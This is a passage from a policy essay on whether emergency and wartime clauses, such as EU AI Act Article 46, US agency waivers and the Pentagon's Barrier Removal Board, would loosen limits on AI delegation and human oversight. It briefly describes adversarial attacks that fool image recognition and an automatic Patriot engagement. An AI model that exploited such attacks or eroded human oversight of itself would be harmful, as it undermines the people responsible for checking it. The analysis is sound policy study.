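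The word "exclusively" keeps this exemption fairly narrow. If a company sells the same invoicing system to a defence ministry and a bank, the system also has a civilian purpose and the company must comply. A military system that the army lends to a hospital comes under the Act while the hospital uses it. The European exemption depends only on how an AI system is used, whereas a British factory in 1914 could qualify for exemption because of who its customer was.

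A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, points out that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which it covers. Suppose a wartime government used AI to choose which homes to search for saboteurs. If it called the searches national security, the Act would not apply and the government would not have to notify anyone under it. If it called them public security, it would have to follow the Act or use the emergency clause, which gives other governments a chance to object. A government in a hurry would therefore have a reason to prefer the first label, although the EU's highest court might not accept it.

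### Article 46 step by step

The provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This assessment checks the system against the Act's technical requirements, including human oversight. The provider does this check itself for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists. Outside assessors mainly check biometric systems, such as face recognition, and products such as medical devices.

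The emergency clause, the AI Act's *Article 46*, lets a regulator admit a system before the provider has finished. Suppose a flood has separated thousands of families, and a relief agency wants to identify survivors with a face-recognition system that is still waiting for its assessment. The procedure would be as follows:

1. The agency or the provider sends a "duly justified request" to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices AI products.
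2. The authority decides whether there are exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, environmental protection, or the protection of "key industrial and infrastructural assets".
3. It must also conclude that the system meets the Act's technical requirements.
4. If it is satisfied, it authorises that system, in its own country only, for a limited period while the provider completes the assessment "without undue delay".
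5. It informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have 15 calendar days to object.
6. If nobody objects, the authorisation stands. Otherwise the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and makes a decision. If the Commission finds the authorisation unjustified, the authority must withdraw it.

In an urgent case, police and civil protection services can start using a system without authorisation, as long as they request it during the use or soon afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results. Discarding the results does not reverse actions already taken because of them, such as an evacuation that rescuers ordered after a system's forecast.

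Article 46 allows a check to happen later but leaves the requirements in place, so the relief agency would still need staff who could overrule the system. A British permit in 1914 let a factory exceed the legal hours, whereas Article 46 is more like letting a factory open before its first inspection, provided it keeps to the legal hours from the first day.

Step 3 is awkward because the authority must conclude that a system complies before anyone has finished the assessment meant to show it. In an emergency, the authority would probably rely heavily on the provider's claims. A provider that checks its own systems may find it easier to finish the check than to convince a regulator, so Article 46 will probably matter most where an outside assessor would take months.

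The time limit is also weak, because Article 46 sets no maximum number of days. The authorisation lasts as long as the assessment takes, so it could continue after the flood is over. The British permits of 1914 expired after a month. The right to object is much stronger than anything in the British orders or the Clean Air Act clause, because 26 other governments can use it. But they might be reluctant to object if they were all fighting the same war and wanted similar authorisations. The people whose faces the system scans have no right to object under this procedure.

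Authorities cannot use Article 46 to authorise something the Act prohibits, because it allows an exception only to the conformity assessment. The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has its own exceptions and a stricter procedure for urgent cases, under which police must seek authorisation within 24 hours.

The EU AI Act also does not let anyone suspend it as a whole. A government that wanted to suspend the Act would probably have to rely on Article 347 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a rarely invoked provision that requires governments to consult one another about measures they take in a war or serious internal disturbance.

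### An emergency clause that started before its rule

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 46 unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for sensitive uses such as benefits, hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

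Article 46 is in a part of the Act that was not postponed, so it took effect on the general start date of 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that this date is unchanged. For 16 months, the emergency clause is in force but there are almost no rules it can relax. The parts of the Act that already apply include its bans on certain practices, duties for the developers of general-purpose models, and most of its transparency rules. A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent began on 2 December 2026.

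An Article 46 authorisation releases one system in one country, whereas the postponement released every system in the high-risk categories in 27 countries for at least a year. Lawmakers made the change through ordinary legislation, explaining that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the change took only about nine months from proposal to law and that the Act's core obligations survived. Because those obligations had never applied, nobody lost a protection they already had.

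The AI Act's transitional rules could matter for longer than its emergency clause. A system on the market before the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same model. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties, provided the first copy went on sale in November 2027 and the design had not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a crisis came in 2027, a government could put an AI benefits system into service without the human oversight the Act requires and legally run it that way for about three years, without using the emergency clause.

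Some countries may not yet have anyone to apply Article 46. Member states had to designate their market surveillance authorities by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in the summer of 2026 that several had not appointed all the required authorities. A relief agency in such a country might switch the system on without authorization, just as many British firms started night shifts without it in 1914.

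### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires governments to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It requires only "adequate" oversight requirements that fit the context, so it limits delegation much less strictly than the AI Act does.

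The Council of Europe's AI treaty excludes national defence entirely. The European Commission's *COM(2025)265* (2025) attributes this to the organisation's 1949 statute, which excludes defence from its work. A government also need not apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.

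"Related to" is far broader than the EU's "exclusively". For example, a system that predicts bread shortages is related to national security if the government fears that shortages will cause riots. SecurityWeek likewise objects that a country can describe almost anything as national security when international tension is high. It quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the treaty's principles "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

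The treaty seems to have no separate emergency clause, and it may not need one because the rights it applies already have them. The Council of Europe (2024) says in its explanatory report that the treaty aims only to apply existing human rights to AI, not to create new ones. The European Convention on Human Rights, for example, lets a state depart from many of its obligations during a war that threatens the life of the nation, as far as the situation strictly requires.

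For now the question is mostly theoretical. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, but only one ratification, by the EU. The convention needs five to take effect.

Ukraine signed the treaty in May 2025, more than three years into the full-scale Russian invasion. It declared that the treaty would not apply to occupied territory until Ukraine regained control, and chose to deal with private companies through "other appropriate measures" rather than apply the treaty's principles to them directly. It did not ask for a general wartime delay. The defence exclusion already covered the systems Ukraine would have most wanted to protect. This is some evidence that a military exemption can make a country at war more willing to accept a civilian rule.

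### Waivers for American agencies

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act, but the White House's budget office sets rules for how agencies use AI. Its April 2025 memorandum requires safeguards for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, keep them under human oversight and, where appropriate, let those affected appeal to a person.

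Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to the budget office.

After a hurricane, for example, a disaster agency might use AI to sort 200,000 requests for aid. If human review of each refusal would delay payments by weeks, the officer could waive the review on the second ground. This may well be the right decision for families with nowhere to sleep. But the memorandum does not require an emergency, so the officer could waive review on the same ground to clear an ordinary backlog.

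The waiver is narrower than the Clean Air Act exemptions because it covers one system and needs reasons specific to that system, but it is weaker because the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver. The safeguards are also easy to remove, since they come from the executive, which can replace them without Congress. The 2025 memorandum replaced one from the previous year. It does not cover national security systems.

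Congress could set firmer limits. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would regulate developers of the most advanced models, but none is law yet, so any waivers in their drafts could change.

### The Barrier Removal Board

The budget office requires officials to justify each waiver, whereas the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts the burden on those who want to keep a rule. Its Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, lists the barriers the strategy targets, which include rules on data sharing, security authorisation, testing, certification, contracting and hiring, and "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". That last category could include almost any internal rule.

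Lopez's article for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, reports a speech in which Pete Hegseth argued that the department's own procedures also needed to be faster. Hegseth complained that engineers could not reach useful military data held in separate programmes. He said obstacles to testing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", and that staff could take them to the deputy secretary.

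Waiving civilian rules in wartime must be right in some cases. If a system that detects incoming drones waits a year for a security certificate, the delay endangers soldiers but usually not the official who caused it. A board that makes someone justify each delay could remove unnecessary rules.

Testing often saves time, because a fault is quicker to repair in a laboratory than after thousands of soldiers depend on the system. Yet the strategy treats oversight and speed as if more oversight always meant less speed. When an official can waive testing at a monthly meeting, testing is no longer the normal condition for using a system, and people who want it have to negotiate for it.

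Good waiver decisions also require people who understand what the missing test would have found. The department has been losing contracting staff through retirements, buyouts and job cuts, which has left it less able to judge requirements even as its power to waive them has grown. The "any lawful use" clause, over which it fell out with Anthropic, adds to the staff's work, because if a supplier no longer restricts risky uses, the department has to manage all of those risks itself. Contracting officers must also judge whether a model is "objective", a new criterion introduced without a method for measuring it.

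The Pentagon's best-known limit on AI delegation is its own Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive that review for urgent military need. Since the directive is not a statute, it seems the board could waive it, although the department might prefer to leave that decision to the deputy secretary.

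The board has no power over banks or hospitals, but its decisions could still affect them through the products that military suppliers sell. Holland & Knight warns that the Pentagon's terms conflict with common commercial safeguards, and suggests that companies may need separate military and civilian products. A company that found separate products too expensive might sell the less restricted version to everyone.

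That is less likely if separate versions are cheap to make. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes an argument that AI companies can easily follow different rules in different markets, because the expensive trained model stays the same and only the paperwork around it changes. Anthropic's contracts fit this argument, since it gave the Pentagon looser terms and kept the stricter ones for commercial customers. The argument is weaker when a rule requires changes to the model itself.

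### Therapy apps during the pandemic

Regulators have relaxed a civilian software rule in an emergency and later restored it. In April 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, announced that it would not object if companies sold certain apps for conditions such as depression and anxiety without its clearance. Covid-19 had closed clinics, and many patients could not see a therapist in person. The policy covered only products that posed no undue risk in the circumstances.

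Companies still legally needed clearance, so this was a form of lapsed enforcement. But the FDA published the policy and its conditions, so a company could find out exactly what the agency had chosen not to enforce, whereas a British manufacturer in 1914 might have acted on a rumour.

The public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and the FDA phased out the policy over the next 180 days. Companies first had to start reporting injuries and malfunctions as usual. After 90 days they had to register their products. By 7 November, a company that wanted to keep selling an uncleared app had to have an application under review, and it could continue selling while the FDA decided.

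Akili, for example, released a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder under the policy in April 2020. The FDA authorised the game two months later, after a review that had begun before the pandemic. In June 2023, a month after the emergency ended, Akili used the policy's remaining months to launch a version for adults, which the FDA authorised in 2024. The relief therefore outlasted the emergency, but both products eventually went through the normal process.

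Another relaxation became permanent in October 2023, when the FDA replaced a temporary pandemic policy with a lasting one. The temporary policy had let makers of devices that monitor patients remotely, such as some thermometers and heart monitors, make certain changes without a new application. The move may have been sensible, since the agency had three years of experience with the changes by then.

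The precedent gives some reason to expect that suspended approval requirements can be restored, since the FDA still had its reviewers, companies still wanted its clearance, and everyone knew the final date. It is weaker evidence that human review can be restored, because the FDA still needs its reviewers when an app reaches patients without clearance, whereas a benefits office that hands decisions to AI may lose its caseworkers.

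### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 could in principle show whether a government at war loosens its civilian AI rules. But the war does not explain the most visible changes of that year, because they all began earlier. The European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in November 2025. Parliament and the national governments agreed on the final text in May 2026, after the war had started, but the reasons they gave in the regulation were late standards and compliance costs. New York had first removed its human review requirement in February 2025. Hegseth signed the Pentagon's strategy seven weeks before the first strikes, and it applies to a military department, so it is not a civilian rule.

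These dates do not rule out smaller changes. An American agency could have waived human review for one system because of the war, and few people outside the agency would have noticed.

The war is also a weak test because governments had few binding limits to relax. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in its twenty jurisdictions were in binding law. The EU's high-risk duties had not yet taken effect. American agencies could already waive their safeguards without an emergency, and Israel, which was much closer to the fighting, had mostly chosen non-binding guidance for civilian AI. By contrast, Britain in 1914 had a factory law that inspectors had enforced for decades, so any relaxation was easy to see. A war that began after December 2027 would be a better test, at least in Europe.

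## Would limits on AI delegation follow the same course?

In a major war, limits on AI delegation would face much the same pressure as limits on factory hours. The government would want more output, firms would complain that the limits slowed them down, and the military exemption would be the easiest to extend. Britain restored its hour limits largely because tired workers produced less, a reason that wouldn't apply to AI systems because they don't get tired.

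### The case for a general release

Suppose a country that enforces limits on AI delegation enters a major war. The military exemption frees the defence ministry from those limits on the first day. The ministry's suppliers ask for the same exemption, then the companies that supply them ask, and then the railways and power companies that serve them all. Britain widened its regulatory exemptions from covering government contracts to covering any work in the national interest in ten months in the First World War, and in less than three in the Second.

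War would also make human review harder to staff. The armed forces would take people from the offices that check benefit decisions and the control rooms that monitor the grid, as they took men from factories in 1915. Factories still needed workers to fill a longer day, whereas an office can drop human review by changing a setting.

Some firms are already dropping human review of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of code changes each developer submitted had roughly doubled, while the share that any person reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%. No law required the review, so the company needed no wartime exemption to do less of it. If a law did require review, suspending that law during a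 war would allow the same decline.

### The case against

Many limits on AI delegation would cover work that has little to do with fighting. Using AI to refuse housing assistance faster, for example, would not produce more missiles. Governments in both world wars left most of their factory law in force, and even the War Office agreed to the prosecution of the Leeds cartridge firm.

Suspending limits on AI would also take protection away from people who are harder to ignore. The British limits of 1914 protected women, teenagers and children, none of whom could vote for Parliament. Limits on AI would protect anyone who claims a benefit or applies for a job, and these people can vote, sue and complain to newspapers.

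Governments would also have military reasons to keep some limits. If several power companies run the same AI model, an enemy who learns how to fool it can attack them all, whereas a tired worker in one factory did not endanger other factories. Keeping staff who can take control of the grid would help defend against an attack on the model.

Neither case depends on the exemption staying narrow in the first months of a war, when frightened governments have usually widened it. The two cases differ on whether anything would narrow it again before the war ended, as the evidence on fatigue did in 1916.

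### Whether human review raises output

People who work with AI usually do better than people who work without it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and found an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations. But judging human review requires comparing the person and AI together with the AI alone, which only 171 of the results allowed. In those, the two together did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On a test with a standard deviation of ten points, a person with AI would score about five points higher than an unaided person, but three or four points lower than the better of the two alone.

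An earlier analysis by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, suggests a reason. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a person and an AI working together did better than the stronger of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better at the task, and worse by 0.54 when the AI was better. Models have improved a great deal since most of these experiments, so people are probably now the weaker partner in many more tasks.

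A medical trial shows how large the gap can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%.

Results vary a lot around the average, depending partly on how people divide the work. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, and the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers. Radiologists still read the scans, so a well-designed limit might be much less burdensome than a rule that a person must check everything.

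In software, human review has become a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than comparable changes to get from the first human review to approval. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review of code is now redundant and gives an appearance of assurance while delaying delivery. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this, because it found that projects adopted only 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people.

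Overall, this evidence favours the case for a general release. In many tasks, dropping human review would raise measured output or leave it unchanged, so a ministry of production would have no reason of its own to restore the rule. The closest precedent is women's night work, which kept the machines running and continued until the armistice.

An important exception is that AI systems work best on data that resemble their training data, and war changes the data. ARI, an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, gives an example in a 2026 paper for Congress. The Pentagon's Maven system had learned to recognise objects mainly from images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. When analysts tried to track refugees in Ukraine with it in 2022, it was of little use until they added Ukrainian images. Civilian systems could have the same problem. A fraud detector trained in peacetime might mistake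 a city's evacuation for a wave of stolen bank cards, and a person would have to notice the error.

Enemies would also try to cause such errors. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made an image-recognition system read it as a speed limit. ARI argues that people can recognise some such attacks that algorithms miss. Where that is true, human review protects output, and a government at war would have a practical reason to keep that review. This probably applies much more to power grids, ports and banks than to sorting job applications.

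### Whether anyone would notice the damage

A factory manager who kept good records could eventually see that a 70-hour week was wasteful. But when a firm drops human review of AI, its usual metrics may all show no problem.

He et al. found that the share of code changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat while human review declined. This may mean that the missing reviews would have caught few problems. But the measure leaves out many defects and doesn't show whether the code will be hard to maintain in five years. The remaining reviews were also less detailed. The share of changes with any human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

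Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same thinning in individual reviewers' work. They compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public software projects during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient in general.

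The AI systems may have improved during the year, which would make the higher approval rates reasonable. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They lean towards habituation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This pattern is suggestive, but a reviewer who finds fewer faults would also write fewer comments. An outsider would have the same difficulty judging whether a wartime agency had relaxed its checks for a good reason.

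Government failures may be even harder to see. Niu, whose history of the Tang eunuchs is cited earlier, compared countries from 2016 to 2024. Those with more capable and more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that these governments handle errors internally before the public hears of them. But capable governments making fewer errors would produce the same pattern, so it is weak evidence on its own. Wartime secrecy would also tend to keep failures from the public.

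Some failures would be obvious, such as a blackout across half a country, so limits would probably return unevenly. Those that prevent sudden disasters could return quickly after the first disaster, while those that prevent thousands of small wrongs, each to a different family, could stay suspended for years. Wartime harm can take decades to show up in statistics, as it did with asbestos in American shipyards.

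### Whether the skills would come back

Factory workers needed no new skills to work a shorter day, but people who have relied on AI may have become worse at their jobs. The best-known evidence of this comes from Polish doctors.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics that began using AI in late 2021. The system marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. As part of a larger trial, the clinics switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so Budzyń and colleagues could see how the doctors performed without it.

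The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

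On days with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would have concluded that the system was helping, although both figures were below the rate before it arrived. (The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment.)

The study has serious limits. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or not, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the decline. After Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The biggest falls were at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, which might partly be chance. The number of advanced adenomas,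 the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who saw several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference well within chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was also not significant after adjusting for differences between patients.

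Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. That is plausible, but the two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian figures for experienced doctors don't rule out a moderate loss. Together, the studies make it quite likely that people who keep doing a job can recover whatever skill they lose.

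But in both countries the doctors never stopped doing examinations, whereas a benefits office might have dismissed its caseworkers. British unions got their customs back in 1919 partly because the skilled men were still there and belonged to a union that could strike. If no person has decided a claim for five years, there may be no organized group of caseworkers left to demand the work back.

Organisations also adapt to a release in ways that make it harder to reverse. To return to the old number of changes per reviewer, the software company would have to roughly double its reviewers or halve its output. Britain's two-shift system lasted for a similar reason, even though firms there only had to change a timetable. The difficulty of reversing a release is therefore another reason to think it would last, but mainly where employers have let people go.

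### Whether rivals would copy a suspension

Long factory hours gave a country little advantage, so other countries had little to gain by copying them. Governor Whitman of New York treated the experience of countries that had tried long hours as a warning.

The wartime incentive to suspend limits could be much stronger with AI. In the military logic ARI sets out, the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and requiring a person to approve each step slows a side down. If one side stops waiting for approval, the other has to do the same or compensate in some other way. The case for removing the requirement is strongest when an enemy is jamming communications, because a drone that needs permission to act cannot get it.

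ARI still wants Congress to require human involvement in decisions to kill, and its reasons are military. Speed helps only if the decisions are good. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile crew had less than ten seconds to decide before it shot down a British Tornado aircraft. The army then kept its launchers on standby so that they could not fire until a person took a deliberate step. An officer later ordered the launchers to be ready, apparently without realising or remembering that the system would then engage automatically, and it shot down a second friendly aircraft. A country that tries to match its rival's speed may make similar errors.

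Rivalry affects the civilian economy less directly. A government would feel pressure to match a rival that had lifted limits on AI delegation in its chip factories or freight railways, since those add to military strength. It would gain very little, apart from the caseworkers' labour, by matching a rival that had stopped human review of housing claims. So rivalry is a reason to lift the limits for war industries and their suppliers, but hardly a reason to lift them everywhere.

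Competition between states makes a suspension harder to end. The factory limits could return in the middle of the war because Britain lost nothing by acting alone. If dropping human review raises output, a government that restored it first would give its enemy an advantage, and after the war it might make the same argument about an economic competitor. ARI also points out that military programmes acquire supporters and that armies come to depend on the systems they have, so each year of delay makes a new limit harder to impose.

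### Rozenshtein on emergencies that do not end

All of this assumes that the war ends. Rozenshtein (2025), the law professor who later analysed Hegseth's threat to Anthropic, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could make emergencies permanent.

Rozenshtein notes that American courts usually defer to a president who cites an emergency or national security. He thinks the real limit on these powers was that emergencies were rare and temporary. He argues that AI changes this because it helps attackers more than defenders. Foreign adversaries could use it to probe power grids, banks and water systems constantly, so the threat would never clearly pass.

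He imagines an AI attack on American infrastructure. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, including the Defense Production Act, and AI systems start to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the response to the next emergency builds on it. The president's AI systems might even help decide what counts as an emergency.

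If he is right, any clause that relaxes a limit on AI delegation "during an emergency" could relax it permanently. The national emergencies the United States declared in 1939 and 1941 outlasted the fighting by years.

Permanent emergencies are older than AI, and most do not affect domestic protections. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 in force, most of which support sanctions on foreign governments and individuals. An emergency can therefore last for decades and stay narrow if few laws depend on it.

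The courts are also less passive than his general pattern suggests. He partly concedes this by listing exceptions, such as the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. The two Anthropic rulings of 2026 are mixed evidence, since only one of the courts deferred.

Most of the powers in his example also add burdens to private firms rather than remove them. A bank that has to screen transactions, for example, must still have a person review loan refusals. The argument is much stronger for the government's own use of AI than for private firms' use, because the executive can itself rewrite many of the American safeguards on government use.

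Another part of Rozenshtein's lecture may matter more for private firms. He observes that officials can delay or misread a president's orders and that nobody can supervise nearly three million federal employees, but says AI could make such control practical. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) expect AI to "come for the federal workforce" eventually. DiNapoli (2026), replying to the lecture in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, calls its concerns important but regards an AI model built around the president as inevitable.

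The Home Office had to give up case-by-case permits in 1940, but an AI system could grant a permit to every firm in the country overnight, or it could examine each application more carefully than any inspector had time to. The outcome would depend on the people who gave it instructions.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could make emergencies expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and could require a person to take part in critical decisions. He admits that a president might veto such a law or read it narrowly, and that the person might approve the AI's decisions without scrutinizing them. Yu and colleagues' reviewers provide some evidence for the last concern.

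### How much of the economy a clause could cover

The wording of an exemption and the size of the war both affect how much activity it releases. A simple example using national accounts can separate the two. All the figures below are assumptions for illustration, not estimates for any real country:

- The country produces 1,000 billion a year. Imports and exports play no part.
- Private firms sell the armed forces 30 billion of goods and services in peacetime and 300 billion in a major war.
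- The firms that sell directly to the military produce half of that value, and their suppliers produce the other half.
- Critical infrastructure, meaning energy, water, transport, communications, health and finance, makes up 300 billion of output. Military work is the same share of it as of the whole economy, which avoids counting anything twice.
- Under a national-interest test, officials also exempt half of whatever remains.

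| What the clause covers | Peacetime | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to the military | 1.5% | 15% |
| Also suppliers' work on those sales | 3% | 30% |
| Also critical infrastructure | 32% | 51% |
| Also other work in the national interest | 66% | 76% |

The peacetime infrastructure figure is 321 billion, or 32% of output. This adds the 30 billion of military work to 300 billion and subtracts the 9 billion that appears in both.

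With the narrow wordings, coverage grows tenfold in wartime, much as Crown work grew in Britain. With the wide wordings, most of the coverage exists before the war starts. A clause that includes critical infrastructure covers slightly more of the economy in peacetime than the supplier clause covers in a major war. The last row depends almost entirely on the guess that officials would agree half the time. If they always agreed, it would be 100% in both columns.

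Exempt firms' share of output is only a rough guide to how much protection people would lose. Electricity might be 2% of the economy, but exempting critical infrastructure would entirely remove a rule about who can take control of the grid. On the other hand, exempt firms might keep human review because they find it useful.

It also matters whether the clause exempts only a supplier's military work or the whole firm. The table counts only the part of a supplier's work that ends up with the military. If suppliers do a fifth of their business for the military and the clause exempts the whole firm, it frees five times as much work at suppliers, and the peacetime figure in the second row rises from 3% to 9%.

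## Drafting an exemption that stays narrow

An exemption that covers only a small part of the economy can still do lasting harm if nobody can end it. Legislators have tried to limit emergency powers with expiry dates, votes, court review and reporting duties, with mixed results.

### Treaties that allow their own suspension

The International Labour Organisation's *Hours of Work (Industry) Convention, 1919* capped industrial work at eight hours a day and 48 a week. Article 14 lets a government suspend the convention "in the event of war" or another emergency that endangers national safety. The government alone decides whether such an emergency exists. It doesn't have to show that longer hours would help, tell anyone about the suspension or say when it will end.

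The convention requires more procedure for a busy season than for a war. A factory with an exceptional rush of orders can exceed the limits only under regulations the government makes after consulting employers and unions. The regulations must cap the extra hours and require at least time and a quarter for them, and the government must report on them to the organisation. By 1949 the organisation required a little more procedure even in emergencies, and a convention on government contracts allowed only a temporary suspension, after consultation.

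The Council of Europe's *Social Charter* (1961) covers rights such as fair pay and reasonable hours. Article 30 lets a state depart from its obligations in a war or other emergency "threatening the life of the nation", but only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The state itself first decides whether there is an emergency, but it must tell the Council's Secretary General what it has done and why, and report when the measures have ended.

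Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, uses the same "strictly required" test. The government must also have "officially proclaimed" the emergency and immediately notify the other member states. The Human Rights Committee, a body of experts, monitors compliance and can criticise a government but cannot cancel its measures.

The covenant also lists rights that no emergency can suspend, including the right to life, freedom of thought, and the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal laws. The list also includes the ban on imprisoning people who cannot meet a contractual obligation, such as a debt. The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains that some rights are on the list because suspending them "can never become necessary".

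A useful test for a limit on AI delegation is whether an emergency could require lifting it. After an earthquake, an agency might have to decide aid claims before a caseworker could read each file. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require the agency to delete its record of those decisions, or a power company to remove the switch that lets staff stop an AI system. The Committee also says that a state may adapt its procedures for remedies in an emergency but must still provide an effective remedy. By analogy, the agency could delay human review but would still have to provide it.

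Governments have often neglected the duty to notify. The Committee complained in 2001 that it sometimes learned of an emergency only by chance, while reading a state's routine report. Governments sent more notices during Covid-19, and the Committee on Human Rights in Times of Emergency's *Interim report* (2020) counted 36 by 5 May 2020.

### The National Emergencies Act

When the US Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, four emergencies were still in force, the earliest from 1933. The Act requires the president to publish each new declaration, which expires after a year unless the president renews it. Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses that the president could not veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court held such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs two-thirds of each house to override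 a veto.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to June 2026. About 48 were then in force, the oldest from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. In August President Trump declared another, on the security of the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). In September he gave the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 its 25th annual renewal (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

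The expiry date has had little effect because the president who benefits from an emergency can renew it alone. Some emergencies seem to have lapsed because nobody renewed them, including those declared over swine flu in 2009 and the electricity grid in 2020. But Trump could declare a new grid emergency six years later.

The Act worked better in September 2005, when President George W. Bush suspended the law on minimum pay for federal construction contracts in the area affected by Hurricane Katrina. George Miller, a Democratic congressman, introduced a resolution under the Act that would have forced a vote in the House. Some Republicans also opposed the suspension, and Bush revoked it after eight weeks. The suspension affected one law in one region, so its opponents could easily say who was losing money.

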